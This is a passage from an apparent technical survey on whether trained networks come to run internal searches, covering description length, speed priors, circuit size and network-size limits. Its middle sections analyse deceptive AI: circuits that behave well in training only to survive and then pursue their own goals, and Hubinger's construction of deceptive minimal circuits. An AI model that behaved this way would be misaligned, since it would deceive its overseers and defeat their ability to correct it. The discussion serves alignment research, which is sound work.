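For programs on a general-purpose computer, this difference hardly matters. Hutter explains that such a computer, fed random bits, outputs a given string with probability roughly 2^−*K*, because the shortest programs contribute most of the total. Nothing guarantees the same for networks. Musat's preliminary investigation suggests that common ways of drawing weights at random, such as from a bell curve, do not reproduce the probabilities that program length would assign. Experiments would have to establish how strongly real training favors short programs, short encodings or large shares.

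Carlsmith also warns against calling something simple just because it is probable from the start. If everyone in a town is equally likely to be a murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but that has nothing to do with program length. The third meaning of simplicity can cause the same confusion. Randomly drawn weights land more often on behaviors with larger shares, so they favor "simple" behaviors in this sense by definition. The substantive claim is that behaviors with short programs have large shares.

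Like *K*, the share belongs to a behavior as a whole. To argue for search from the share, one would have to divide it into the weight settings that produce the behavior by searching and those that produce it in some other way. The total doesn't show which part is larger.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a goal

Even if a short search can generate a complicated policy, looking for the shortest search that explains a policy may not reveal the objective behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this method fails for a person whose rationality is unknown. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains the person's reasoning ability and biases. An observer who knows the policy perfectly tries to recover the pair.

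Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the pair of planner and reward function with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity doesn't solve this, because three useless pairs come within a constant of the minimum. The first has a planner that always returns the observed policy and a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward and a reward function that gives one point for doing what the person does and zero otherwise. The third reverses both parts of the second, so the planner picks the action with the lowest reward and the reward function gives minus one point for doing what the person does.

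The proof uses the fact that running a pair's planner on its reward gives the policy. A program can therefore run the simplest pair to get the policy, then wrap the policy in one of the three useless forms. Each step adds only a few instructions in any reasonable language, so the useless pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest one. A similar argument shows that reversing both parts of any pair gives a pair that is about equally simple. An observer who had found the person's true goals would thus have no reason based on length to prefer them to their exact opposite.

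The paper argues, but does not prove, that the pair a sensible human judge would choose is considerably more complex than the useless ones. Such a pair would have to specify exactly how strong each bias is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. The paper also sketches a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

Their result concerns an outside observer, not what training produces, but it exposes a loophole in the idea of a policy with a short search behind it. The second of the useless pairs is technically a search, but its reward function contains the entire policy, so the description gets no shorter. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a bottle cap, which one can always describe as pursuing the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Any policy can be written as a search this way by adding a few instructions. A search compresses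 a policy only if its objective and world model are much shorter than the policy's other descriptions.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description by calculating their probabilities. They call a system a "device" if an observer describes it by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" if the observer describes it by the goal it pursues. They start by treating the two as equally probable, then use Bayes' rule to update those probabilities based on how likely the observed behavior is under each.

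In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depends on the previous move and the kind of cell ahead, which gives 24 combinations. In the agent descriptions, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and usually, but not always, makes the best move. Each description's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the observed moves. A lower score is better, and dividing it by 0.693 gives a length in bits.

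| Behavior | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |

When the triangle runs in circles, the device description is about 28 bits shorter. When it goes straight to a balloon, the agent description is about 10 bits shorter, or odds of more than 900 to 1 in favor of an agent. Even when it takes a long detour, the triangle looks more like an agent than a device.

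The agent descriptions have an advantage over a network because their length doesn't include the map of the grid or the best route to each balloon. It includes only the choice among four goals and the moves that don't fit. In terms of the inequality, the world model and the search add no length, so only the objective counts. Even the simplest route-finding program would take more than ten bits, though over a long enough series of trips it would save more bits than it takes. Orseau and colleagues recognize a related limit in theory. If only length counts and devices can be arbitrary programs, then some devices are programs that plan. Describing an agent as a device therefore never adds more than a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter for agents.

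One of their examples shows why a short description in terms of goals is weak evidence of search. AlphaGo, the program that defeated top human Go players, combined a tree search with neural networks, one of which proposed moves. That network plays at a high level without the search. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. The short description fits the behavior well whether or not the network compares moves internally.

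We can settle such a question only by looking at the algorithm itself. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a bet by Bob, who has been playing confidently. She might want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she might want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have judged from his confidence that he is ahead. Her call fits both explanations. The two programs they write for her differ in a couple of lines, with one estimating her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behavior. A reader can tell at once which Alice wants money, provided that the variable names mean what they appear to mean.

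## Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it counts the space a search saves but not the extra computing it does. Other measures count both length and time, but they differ enormously in how many bits they add for each computing step. In the maze example, that number determines whether the search program or the list of moves counts as simpler.

### One bit per doubling

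The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a very mild charge. His measure *Kt* adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits:

*Kt*(*x*) = min [length(*p*) + log₂ time(*p*)],

where the minimum is over all programs *p* that output *x*. A program pays one extra bit each time its running time doubles, so a million steps cost about 20 bits and a billion steps about 30.

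The logarithm comes from a method that finds programs by trying them all in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every program of up to *i* bits, giving a program of *l* bits 2^(*i* − *l*) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. A program of *l* bits that needs *t* steps therefore finishes in the first phase whose number is at least *l* + log₂ *t*. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so finding *x* takes about 2^*Kt*(*x*) steps in total. One more bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, so it adds as much work as doubling the time needed to try each one. *Kt* thus counts the time spent running a program during the search, but not the time spent running it again whenever someone needs an answer.

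The speed prior applies the same idea to the probabilities that hypotheses have before any evidence comes in. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, wanted such a prior over possible histories of the universe, assuming that a computer generates them. He postulated that outputs that take the most efficient method longer than *t* to compute should together have a probability inversely proportional to *t*. One procedure that produces such a distribution tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if that took *i* tosses, allows 2^*i* steps. It then runs a program whose bits also come from coin tosses, halving the allowance for every bit the program reads. Schmidhuber concluded that the universe has at most a one in 2^*n* chance of lasting 2^*n* times longer than it has lasted so far. He later made the distribution the subject of a separate paper, *The Speed Prior* (2002).

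Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that is closer to *Kt*. It gives each program the weight

2^(−length) / time,

so a program's weight halves with each additional bit of length and with each doubling of its running time. They also proved that Schmidhuber's own prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to one with the weight 2^(−2 × length) / time. Schmidhuber's version therefore charges two bits for each bit of length. Despite its name, it cares less about speed, relative to length, than *Kt* does.

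Both priors favor fast programs most clearly in the long run. If one program prints an endless sequence quickly while others fall further and further behind, the slow programs' share of the total weight shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. For a single output of fixed size, length still dominates, because a program that is *k* bits longer must be 2^*k* times as fast to have the same weight under the variant. Filan and colleagues showed that, on any sequence a reasonably fast program generates, the number of errors made by a predictor using their variant grows only as the logarithm of the sequence's length. But no method computes either prior in polynomial time, so nobody could train a network by applying them directly.

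### The maze with time charged

The maze from the last section had a path of 100,000 moves. The list of moves took about 158,500 bits and the breadth-first search about 4,000. Suppose the maze has 1,000,000 cells and the search examines all of them before it writes out the path. If examining a cell and writing a move each take one step, the search takes 1,100,000 steps, while printing the stored list takes 100,000.

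| Charge for time | Search (bits) | Stored list (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 158,500 |
| Logarithm of steps (*Kt*) | 4,020 | 158,517 |
| 0.1 bits per step | 114,000 | 168,500 |
| 1 bit per step | 1,104,000 | 258,500 |

Under *Kt*, the search pays 20 bits for more than a million steps, and its advantage hardly changes. At one bit per step, the list is less than a quarter as expensive as the search. The two cost the same when the price *c* of a step satisfies

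4,000 + 1,100,000*c* = 158,500 + 100,000*c*,

which gives a *c* of about 0.15 bits. Above that price the list wins.

The break-even rate depends on details that barely affect *Kt*. For example, a real computer needs more than one instruction to examine a cell. With 20 instructions per cell, the search's *Kt* rises by only about four bits, but the break-even rate falls from 0.15 to less than 0.01 bits per step.

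For the list to win under *Kt*, the search would have to run about 2^154,500 times as long as the list program. Only the blindest searches run for anything like that long. A program that ignored the map and tried every sequence of 100,000 three-way moves would have to try 3^100,000 of them, or about 2^158,500, so its running time alone would add as many bits as the list. *Kt* therefore removes the advantage of blind enumeration, but it adds almost nothing for a search that uses the map to avoid revisiting cells. The penalty can still be far too small for practical purposes. A program that visited all 4.8 × 10^44 legal chess positions once would add only about 150 bits for its running time, though no computer could ever finish.

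With several mazes, the result also depends on whether running time is averaged over the mazes or summed. Suppose the policy has to solve *N* mazes of this size, and each step of an average run adds one bit to the total. The lists grow by 158,500 bits per maze, while the search program stays the same length and its average run is no longer than before. The search therefore has the smaller total from seven mazes on (1,104,000 bits against 1,209,500 at seven). If every step on every maze adds one bit instead, the search always has the larger total, because each new maze adds 1,100,000 bits to it and only 258,500 to the total for the lists.

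### Circuit size

A third measure is circuit size, the number of gates in a loop-free circuit that computes the policy. Each repetition of a loop in a program needs its own gates, so circuit size grows roughly in proportion to running time rather than logarithmically.

Running time corresponds only loosely to circuit size. The standard conversion from program to circuit lays out the program's computation on a grid, with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. A program that runs for *t* steps uses at most about *t* memory cells, so the circuit needs at most some constant times *t*² gates. This bound appears in *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022), a survey of work on speed priors as a safety measure, which also cautions that some programs have much smaller circuits. A program can stop early when the maze is easy, but a circuit uses all its gates on every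 input, including those it needs only for searching hard mazes.

Limiting circuit size also limits description length. By Ginsberg's count, a circuit of 1,000 gates and 20 sensors can be described in about 24,000 bits. The reverse doesn't hold, because a short program may need an enormous circuit. Running time alone wouldn't work as a prior, because infinitely many programs can have the same running time, and the survey recommends circuit size partly for this reason.

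A simple circuit that searches the maze floods it from the start. In each round, a cell becomes marked if it was already marked or has a marked neighbor with no wall in between, which takes about eight gates per cell. The flood needs 100,000 rounds to reach the exit, and each round covers 1,000,000 cells, so the circuit has about 8 × 10^11 gates, not counting those that trace the path back. A circuit that memorizes the solution to one fixed maze needs no gates, because each output is a constant.

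If there are several mazes, a memorizing circuit has to identify which one it has been given and switch each output accordingly. With two yes/no outputs per move, that takes at most about 200,000 gates per maze, so memorizing uses fewer gates than searching until there are about four million mazes. Better designs would shrink both circuits and change that number. Still, the result is very different from the one for program length, where the search was already shorter for a single maze.

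A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between an input and an output. Even a large lookup table can have low depth, because a circuit can check every entry at the same time and then combine the results in pairs. For 20 yes/no inputs, such a circuit has a depth of about 25, although it may contain millions of gates. Penalizing depth alone therefore does not discourage memorizing.

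### The conjecture about minimal circuits

Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimizers, because a mesa-optimizer does optimization at run time that the base optimizer could have done during training. Under such a penalty, the base optimizer does better to find good heuristics in advance and store them. The researchers also made the "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

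Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had asked in a forum post, *Open question*, the related question of whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon". By this he meant a system with goals of its own that predicts well only because, for example, it has realized that only good predictors survive. Under other conditions it might stop predicting well and pursue those goals. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit could never be a daemon, because if a daemon does complicated reasoning to answer the question "Should I predict well?", a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and go straight to "yes".

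He also explained why this was hard to prove. The natural proof would show how to build a smaller circuit from any daemon. But the daemon's useful computation might be scrambled, as in cryptography, so that no efficient procedure could separate it from the rest. A smaller circuit could exist without any practical way to construct it. Christiano didn't think the question mattered much for its own sake, because almost all realistic learning procedures are also strongly biased toward simplicity.

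Christiano's intuition covers less than the 2019 conjecture. In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that evolution gave humans goals such as eating tasty food and making friends because they lacked the computing power to work out everything from the single goal of leaving descendants. A minimal circuit built to do as well as humans might save gates in the same way, by pursuing the useful subgoals directly, and it would keep pursuing them where they no longer help. Christiano agreed and limited his argument to systems that do the task as a means to some further end. Pressure for small circuits may thus remove the reasoning about whether to cooperate but leave an optimizer in place.

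Another commenter noted that for some problems, a minimal circuit has to run an optimizer. Suppose the task is to simulate any given computer program for a fixed number of steps. If the program simulates a person making plans, the smallest circuit has to simulate that planning. Christiano had already said that a proof would need to exclude problems with an agent built into them. The interesting question is whether ordinary problems, whose definitions don't include agents or search, ever have minimal circuits that search.

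### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that minimal circuits can be deceptive, by which he meant performing well in training and then failing in a harmful way elsewhere.

1. Take a set of tasks, each with its own situations, actions and rewards. Let *C* be the smallest circuit whose average score over the whole set is at least *B*. Assume that *C* works by learning, meaning that it searches for a good policy for whichever task it receives and then runs that policy. Assume also that the set contains one bad task, for which the policy that *C* finds is deceptive.
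2. Merge the set into a single large task. It begins by choosing one of the original tasks at random, each with the same probability, and then continues exactly as that task would, without ever crossing into another.
3. Compare the two requirements. A policy's expected score on the merged task is the average of its scores on the separate tasks. Scoring at least *B* on the merged task is therefore the same condition as averaging at least *B* over the set. The same circuits meet both conditions, so *C* is also the smallest circuit for the merged task, and it behaves deceptively whenever the bad task comes up.

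The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption in the first step. A commenter observed that the proof uses no facts about deception and doesn't use the assumption that *C* searches. Any property of *C*, including being a search, would pass from the set of tasks to the merged task in the same way. Hubinger accepted this and said that the details about search were meant to make the assumptions plausible. For the question of whether small circuits search, then, the proof shows that one varied task can stand in for a set of tasks, but it doesn't show that *C* learns at all.

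Hubinger's argument that it does uses tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". People solve such tasks by machine learning, and he found it quite plausible that the fastest way to solve all of them is also some form of machine learning. For a few tasks, the smallest circuit would probably be a lookup table. But the table grows with the number of tasks, whereas a learning algorithm takes about the same amount of computation for each task, so at some point the table becomes larger than the learning algorithm.

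If the assumption holds, a strict limit on the outer circuit doesn't impose the same limit on the policies it finds and runs, because the quickest way to find a policy that works may produce one that is simple and slow. Hubinger called this problem "forwarding the guarantee" and left it open.

### Would the fastest program search?

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, objected in the comments on Hubinger's post that it "would be pretty strange" for the fastest program to be one that learns. People use machine learning to classify images because they don't know how to write the program directly. If they could find the direct program, it would be faster. Christiano hoped the fastest program would contain no deception because it does no unnecessary computation. Shah argued that, for the same reason, it would contain the result of a search but not the search itself. If there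 were several possible tasks, the program could use a series of "if" tests to identify its task and then run the best policy for it.

Shah also pointed out that without a preference for short programs, learning has to compete with a lookup table. The table can be very fast, and it needs to cover only the situations that actually come up, as in the 40-move chess game. If chance makes the table so large that lookups become too slow, a program could still combine stored answers at a higher level of abstraction.

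Hubinger gave two answers. First, he said a minimal circuit differs from a fastest program because it has to be small in width as well as depth, so a giant table would "definitely lose out". The maze figures support this only when the set of tasks is large enough. Second, he said some families of tasks are so large that a table fails even if only speed matters. His example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, a bowl-shaped curve or surface. He would be "pretty surprised" if something like gradient descent weren't the fastest method for a family that includes every such function. Even a finite family could be large enough that looking up the answer takes longer than computing it.

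Shah conceded that a table can't cover infinitely many inputs, although he noted that any real system faces a finite number. He still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. He thought that one learns at run time when one doesn't know enough to write the heuristics down.

The convex example can support either of them, depending on how the program receives the function. Suppose the function is a parabola and the program receives its coefficients, as in *ax*² + *bx* + *c* with *a* positive. The lowest point is at −*b*/(2*a*), and the program can compute it in a few operations without considering any alternatives, as Shah expected. Now suppose the program can only request the curve's height at one point at a time, and there are a million points. Comparing the heights of two neighboring points in the middle shows which half contains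 the minimum, so about 20 comparisons find it. No stored formula could replace them, because the program has no information about the curve until it requests heights. Here the fast program does generate candidates and score them, and the search is short and takes little computation because each comparison rules out half of the remaining candidates. The maze search has no such shortcut and may have to look at every cell.

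A charge for running time penalizes a search according to how many candidates it has to examine, so it doesn't rule out search in general. It also gives no advantage to memorizing when the necessary information arrives only at run time. Neither Hubinger nor Shah proved anything about which natural families of tasks would favor search under such a charge and which would favor memorizing.

A commenter on Christiano's post, probably Christiano himself, later called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to the original question, since a minimal circuit may learn internally and so produce a deceptive optimizer. But he thought it was still unclear whether the search for small circuits contributes to this problem or only the learning inside them causes it. If only the learning does, developers might train a system to apply the same preference for using less computation to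 its own internal searches. He didn't know whether this would work but thought Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't deter people from trying it.

### Speed priors after 2019

Most later work on speed priors in AI safety has dealt with this forwarding problem. The 2022 survey describes several attempts. James Lucassen studied a toy learner that starts one program after another and runs them all a few steps at a time. He looked for a setting in which the fastest such learner would also pick the fastest inner program, but the outcome varied too much with small changes in the setting for him to draw general conclusions. He also considered circuits in which each gate's output can feed at most one other gate. These avoid some of the standard problems but seem too weak for interesting tasks.

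Paul Colognese compared penalizing a program's longest run with penalizing its average run. If only the longest run is penalized, the program can use the spare computing time on easy inputs for something its designers didn't want. Penalizing the average run removes this slack. He proposed rewarding a network for producing its answer at an earlier layer when it can. He also proposed starting with a small network and enlarging it until it performs well, but admitted this would be very uncompetitive with ordinary training.

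The survey also notes that running time depends on the machine. To check whether a string of length *N* consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones, a simple theoretical computer with one memory tape needs a number of steps proportional to *N* log *N*, while one with two tapes needs a number proportional to *N*. For a string of a million symbols, log *N* is about 20. Under *Kt*, a factor of 20 adds only about four bits. Under a charge proportional to running time, it could easily change which of two programs scores better, so a claim that the fastest policy does or doesn't search has to specify the machine.

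Training is also unlikely to find the smallest circuit for a hard problem. The survey cites a 2020 result by the computer scientist Rahul Santhanam. Assuming an unproven conjecture, the result links the difficulty of determining minimal circuit size to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Private-key cryptography depends on such functions, so a training method that reliably found minimal circuits in a reasonable time would threaten modern encryption. Real training can only approximate the minimal circuits under dispute, and the approximation may favor different programs.

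None of these measures shows how real training trades description length against running time, which is the important quantity. Carlsmith made a rough estimate for a related case, a model that pursues its own goals and works out on each input that it should behave well in training. He assumed a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the extra reasoning takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1 percent of the available computation. It also allows the model to have a simpler goal, which by his estimate saves at most 0.0001 percent of the weights. He guessed that the extra time would matter more than the saved weights. But he described the calculation as "very initial and hazy", because a network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work or remember the conclusion from one input to the next.

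Carlsmith's comparison concerns ten extra steps, but a search through many candidates could take up most of a network's computation. Search could also save far more weights than a simpler goal does, if the alternative is storing many answers or rules. His percentages therefore don't apply to the compression argument, but his doubts about them do. He wasn't sure that training is precise enough to respond to differences of this size, and thought other factors, such as how early developers stop training, could easily outweigh them.

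## Fitting a search into a network of fixed size

Levin's *Kt* and circuit size penalize running time, but a long search can make up for the penalty if it saves enough bits. A trained network does about the same amount of arithmetic for every input, so a program that needs more steps than this allows doesn't fit, however short it is. The fourth premise of the compression argument therefore depends on whether a network can run the short program at all.

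### Plans that are small and fast

Researchers first answered this question for universal plans. Jonsson and Bäckström describe a task by listing facts, each true or false, and actions, each with the conditions it requires and the facts it changes. Their universal plans pick an action for each state, as Ginsberg's did, but can also signal that the goal has been reached or that the plan has stopped without reaching it. A plan is complete if it reaches the goal from every state where that is possible. It is fast if the time per decision grows only polynomially with the size of the task, for example with its square or cube, and small if its length and working memory do too.

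A complete plan is easy to construct if it only has to be fast. A table can store, for each state, the first action of a shortest route to the goal. A task with 100 true-or-false facts has 2^100 states, about 10^30, but the agent can find the right entry in 100 steps by checking the facts one at a time.

A complete plan is also easy to write if it only has to be small. A single program can take the rules, the goal and the current state as input, find a shortest route, carry out the route's first action and start again from the new state. The program's length doesn't grow with the task, and it needs little memory because it can generate a route one action at a time without storing all of it. But it may run for exponentially many steps.

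This planner has to find a shortest route each time, or the agent may never reach its goal. Suppose the goal is to open a door, and the room also has a lamp. A planner that accepts longer routes might return "turn the lamp off, then open the door" when the lamp is on, and "turn the lamp on, then open the door" when it is off. Either route would work if completed, but the agent carries out only the first action before it plans again, so it switches the lamp on and off forever.

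Jonsson and Bäckström proved that some tasks have no plan that is small, fast and complete, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is an endless series of problem classes, each apparently harder than the one before. It would collapse if the classes stopped getting harder at some level, and computer scientists widely believe that they don't.

The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables satisfies every clause. A clause is a condition such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

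For *n* variables, there are (2*n*)³ = 8*n*³ possible clauses. Jonsson and Bäckström build a planning task in which the agent can set each variable to true or false, once, and can mark a clause as satisfied when one of its parts is true. The goal is to have all 8*n*³ clauses marked. For a particular formula, the agent starts with every clause that is not in the formula already marked, so it can reach the goal exactly when the formula has a solution. No action undoes another, so the agent takes at most 8*n*³ + 2*n* steps, or 8,020 for ten variables.

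Suppose that a small, fast and complete plan exists for each *n*. We could then test a formula by starting the plan in the matching state and seeing whether it reports success. The test would be quick, because the plan would make few decisions and make each one quickly. The plan might be extremely hard to discover, but the same plan would serve for every formula with *n* variables, so it would be a fixed, reasonably short piece of advice for that input size. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1982 that the hierarchy collapses if such advice is enough to solve NP problems quickly.

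The weights of a trained network would also be one. The theorem covers networks of polynomial size that run for a polynomial number of steps, whether they search, follow rules or use a method nobody has thought of. Jonsson and Bäckström point out that it still applies when plans use Schoppers's variables. Ginsberg's counting argument had shown that most policies are large but didn't identify one. The policy in this theorem has a very short description, because a program of constant length computes it, but it has no form that is both small and fast.

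Bart Selman proved a related result for stacking blocks in 1994. Under a similar assumption, there is a goal that no small, fast plan always reaches in the fewest moves. An agent that accepts longer solutions can still stack blocks easily, but in the 3-SAT task a small, fast plan sometimes fails to reach the goal at all.

Jonsson and Bäckström's result means that nobody should expect small, fast plans for arbitrary tasks, but they consider it almost certain that some interesting classes of tasks have such plans. The planner described above is already small, fast and complete for tasks such as mazes, where a program can find shortest routes in polynomial time. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, a later version of the work by Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, also lets plans use random numbers. For a restricted class of tasks, they found small and fast randomized plans that are complete in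 a suitably adapted sense, although planning in that class is as hard as planning in general. When they compared their randomized planner with a conventional one, neither was consistently faster.

### Rules that fit and policies that don't

Researchers in reinforcement learning have compared how large a network has to be to represent the rules of an environment with how large it has to be to represent the best policy. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an environment whose state *s* is a number between 0 and 1. The agent has two actions, which lead to the states

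2*s* mod 1 and 2*s* + 2^−*H* mod 1,

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole part of the number and *H* is roughly how many steps ahead the agent's rewards still matter.

In binary, doubling *s* moves every digit one place to the left and drops the first. The agent earns a point whenever the first digit is 1. The second action also adds 2^−*H*, which, ignoring carries, flips the digit that has just arrived at place *H*. That digit reaches the front *H* − 1 steps later, so the agent should take the second action exactly when digit *H* + 1 of the current state is 0, to turn it into a 1.

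The graph of the rule for each action has at most three straight pieces. The best policy switches between the two actions so often that it has 2^(*H*+1) pieces, about 2.1 million for *H* = 20. A network with one hidden layer of *d* neurons can represent a function with at most *d* + 1 pieces. Dong and colleagues proved that even a policy earning 92 percent of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with *H*, which is more than any network with a fixed number of layers and a number of neurons polynomial in *H* can produce. If the agent uses the rules to plan *k* steps ahead and a network estimates only the reward after that, the network needs 2^*k* times fewer pieces.

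This result favors depth at least as much as it favors search. The best policy has a short program that does no searching. It doubles *s* and drops the whole part *H* times, then checks whether the remaining fraction is below one half. About *H* layers with a few neurons each could approximate this, while a shallow network would have to be enormous.

Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with rules of at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6 percent of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. A second method, designed to produce more jagged rules, gave policies with more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 percent of cases. In one environment with a 765-piece policy, a standard method without planning did not come close to the best reward, even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million practice runs, but planning three steps ahead with learned rules did.

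The researchers did not find the same gap in realistic simulations, including those of robot hands and humanoid bodies. Large enough networks matched the best known performance there without planning. Planning sped up learning but gave no further benefit once training had run long enough.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, measured complexity by the size of the fixed-depth circuit needed instead of the number of straight pieces. In their simplest example, the state is a row of *n* bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all are 0. A small fixed-depth circuit can compute these rules. The value of a state, meaning the reward an agent can still expect from it, depends on whether the number of 1s is even, because flipping two bits never changes that. No fixed-depth circuit of polynomial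 size can compute whether the number of 1s is even.

But an agent can play well without knowing the value. It can keep flipping pairs of 1s, and if a single 1 is left over, no other policy would have earned anything either. Zhu and colleagues proved their results for values, and a task with a hard value function can still have an easy policy.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) closed this gap with a task built on 3-SAT. The agent receives a formula with *n* variables. Its first action is either to give up, which earns half a point at the end, or to continue. If it continues, it sets the variables one at a time and earns one point if its choices make the formula true and nothing otherwise. The best first action therefore depends on whether the formula has a solution.

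The rules are easy to compute because checking a choice of values only requires going through the clauses. Feng and Zhong proved that a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many neurons can represent them. They also proved that no such network can represent the best policy if, as is very widely believed, fixed-depth circuits with majority gates cannot solve every problem in NP. They assume that each neuron stores numbers with limited precision, as real hardware does.

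Such a network can store the world model but can't run the search needed to make good decisions with it. A program that tries every choice of values is only a few lines long, but with 50 variables it may have to try 2^50 of them, about 10^15. Better methods exist, but every known one takes exponential time in the worst case. The network can't run the short program in one pass, so the program offers no compression there. No set of rules that fits in the same network can play perfectly either, so any policy that training produces will get some formulas wrong.

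In other tasks the policy is easy to represent. Feng and Zhong describe one where an agent computes a circuit's output one gate at a time. A shallow network can represent the best policy, which picks gates whose inputs are ready, but under a similar assumption it can't represent the value of the starting position. The rules can also be the hardest part to represent. Dong and colleagues note that part of the environment may behave in arbitrarily complicated ways without affecting the reward. An agent that stored a full model of the environment would then need far more weights than one that learned the policy directly.

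Zhu and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and then fitted small networks to the data, as did Feng and Zhong. In both studies the networks reproduced the rules most accurately and the values least accurately, and in Feng and Zhong's experiments the policies came in between. This is weak evidence about large gaps, because the policies came from trained agents, which are networks themselves, so a network of the right size could have reproduced them exactly.

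### The cost of a loop

Even a search that finishes quickly may take up a lot of space in a feedforward network. The input passes through each layer only once, so the network has to store every repetition of a loop separately.

For the maze with a path of 100,000 steps, the breadth-first search took about 4,000 bits and the list of moves took 158,500. If a network floods the maze outward from the start, one step per layer, and the weights for one layer take 500 bits, the flood takes 50 million bits, over 300 times as many as the list. This is because the network can use the same weights for every cell, but each layer needs its own set. Both lengths are proportional to the path, at 500 bits per step for the flood and 1.585 for the list, so the ratio is the same for a longer path. The flood is shorter only if training includes more than about 315 mazes of this size.

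A network needs fewer layers if each layer computes more. It can first record which pairs of cells are within one step of each other, then combine these records to find the pairs within two steps, then four, and so on. After 17 rounds it has covered paths of up to 131,072 steps. With a million cells, however, it must track 10^12 pairs in every round.

Training also has to produce each copy of the loop separately, because gradient descent adjusts each layer's own weights. A step the network performs correctly in layer 10 doesn't appear in layer 11 unless training produces it there too. Training can be difficult even when designers build the loop in. Dong and colleagues tried a network whose structure imitated repeated planning steps. It had enough capacity to represent the values in their toy environment, but they found it hard to train.

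Transformers, the networks behind current language models, reuse weights across tokens but not across layers. Each layer applies the same weights to every token at once, which could let a network evaluate many candidates in parallel. But none of these evaluations could use the result of another in the same layer, so a transformer needs ten sets of weights to improve a plan in ten successive steps. A recurrent network can use one set for all ten, because it feeds the output of each step back into the same weights.

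A transformer can also loop by writing text. Each new token becomes part of the input and the same weights run again, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens has applied 100,000 layers in sequence. The theorems about shallow networks limit what the model can do in one pass, but they restrict a search spread over many tokens much less. Such a search has to go through the text, however, and every token takes time.

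### Vendrov's fixed budget

Vendrov's 2022 rebuttal of the compression argument starts from the same difference between writing a program and training a network. He argues that people see search as the natural short solution because they usually write programs when human time is scarce and computer time is plentiful, so they look for the shortest program that solves the problem exactly. If computing time doesn't matter, that program is usually a search with a simple objective. An extreme case is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It is probably about the shortest sorting program there is, but it is useless for a long list.

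Deep learning fixes the amount of computation in advance and looks for the weights that give the best approximate answer within that limit. Vendrov gives the example of a budget of 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. He argues that under such a budget, one can no longer count on the "compression trick" of replacing a policy with a search for the policy, because the search uses computation and memory that a better policy could have used. Vendrov thinks gradient descent doesn't favor short programs nearly strongly enough to make up for this, if it favors them at all. It might instead find a loose bundle of heuristics, or something for which people have no good intuitions.

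Breadth-first search of the maze fails on this budget, even with 5 billion operations. In 50 steps it gets only 50 cells from the start, and just marking which of the million cells it has reached takes 125 kilobytes.

A network performs the same arithmetic whether or not that arithmetic is useful, so the budget does not penalize a search that fits into otherwise idle capacity. Vendrov's argument is about what else the network could have done with the computation, and that varies from task to task.

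The environment of Dong and colleagues allows a rough comparison. With *H* = 20, a shallow network that represents the best policy directly needs about 2.1 million neurons. A planner that looks ten steps ahead needs a network of only about 2,000 neurons to estimate the reward after those steps, but it has to run that network once for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible action sequences, for a total of about 2.1 million neuron evaluations. Brute-force planning therefore needs about 1,000 times fewer weights but almost as much computation, so it helps only when weights are the limit. A single network that could not reuse weights within a pass would have to store 1,024 copies of the smaller network, which would eliminate the saving in weights.

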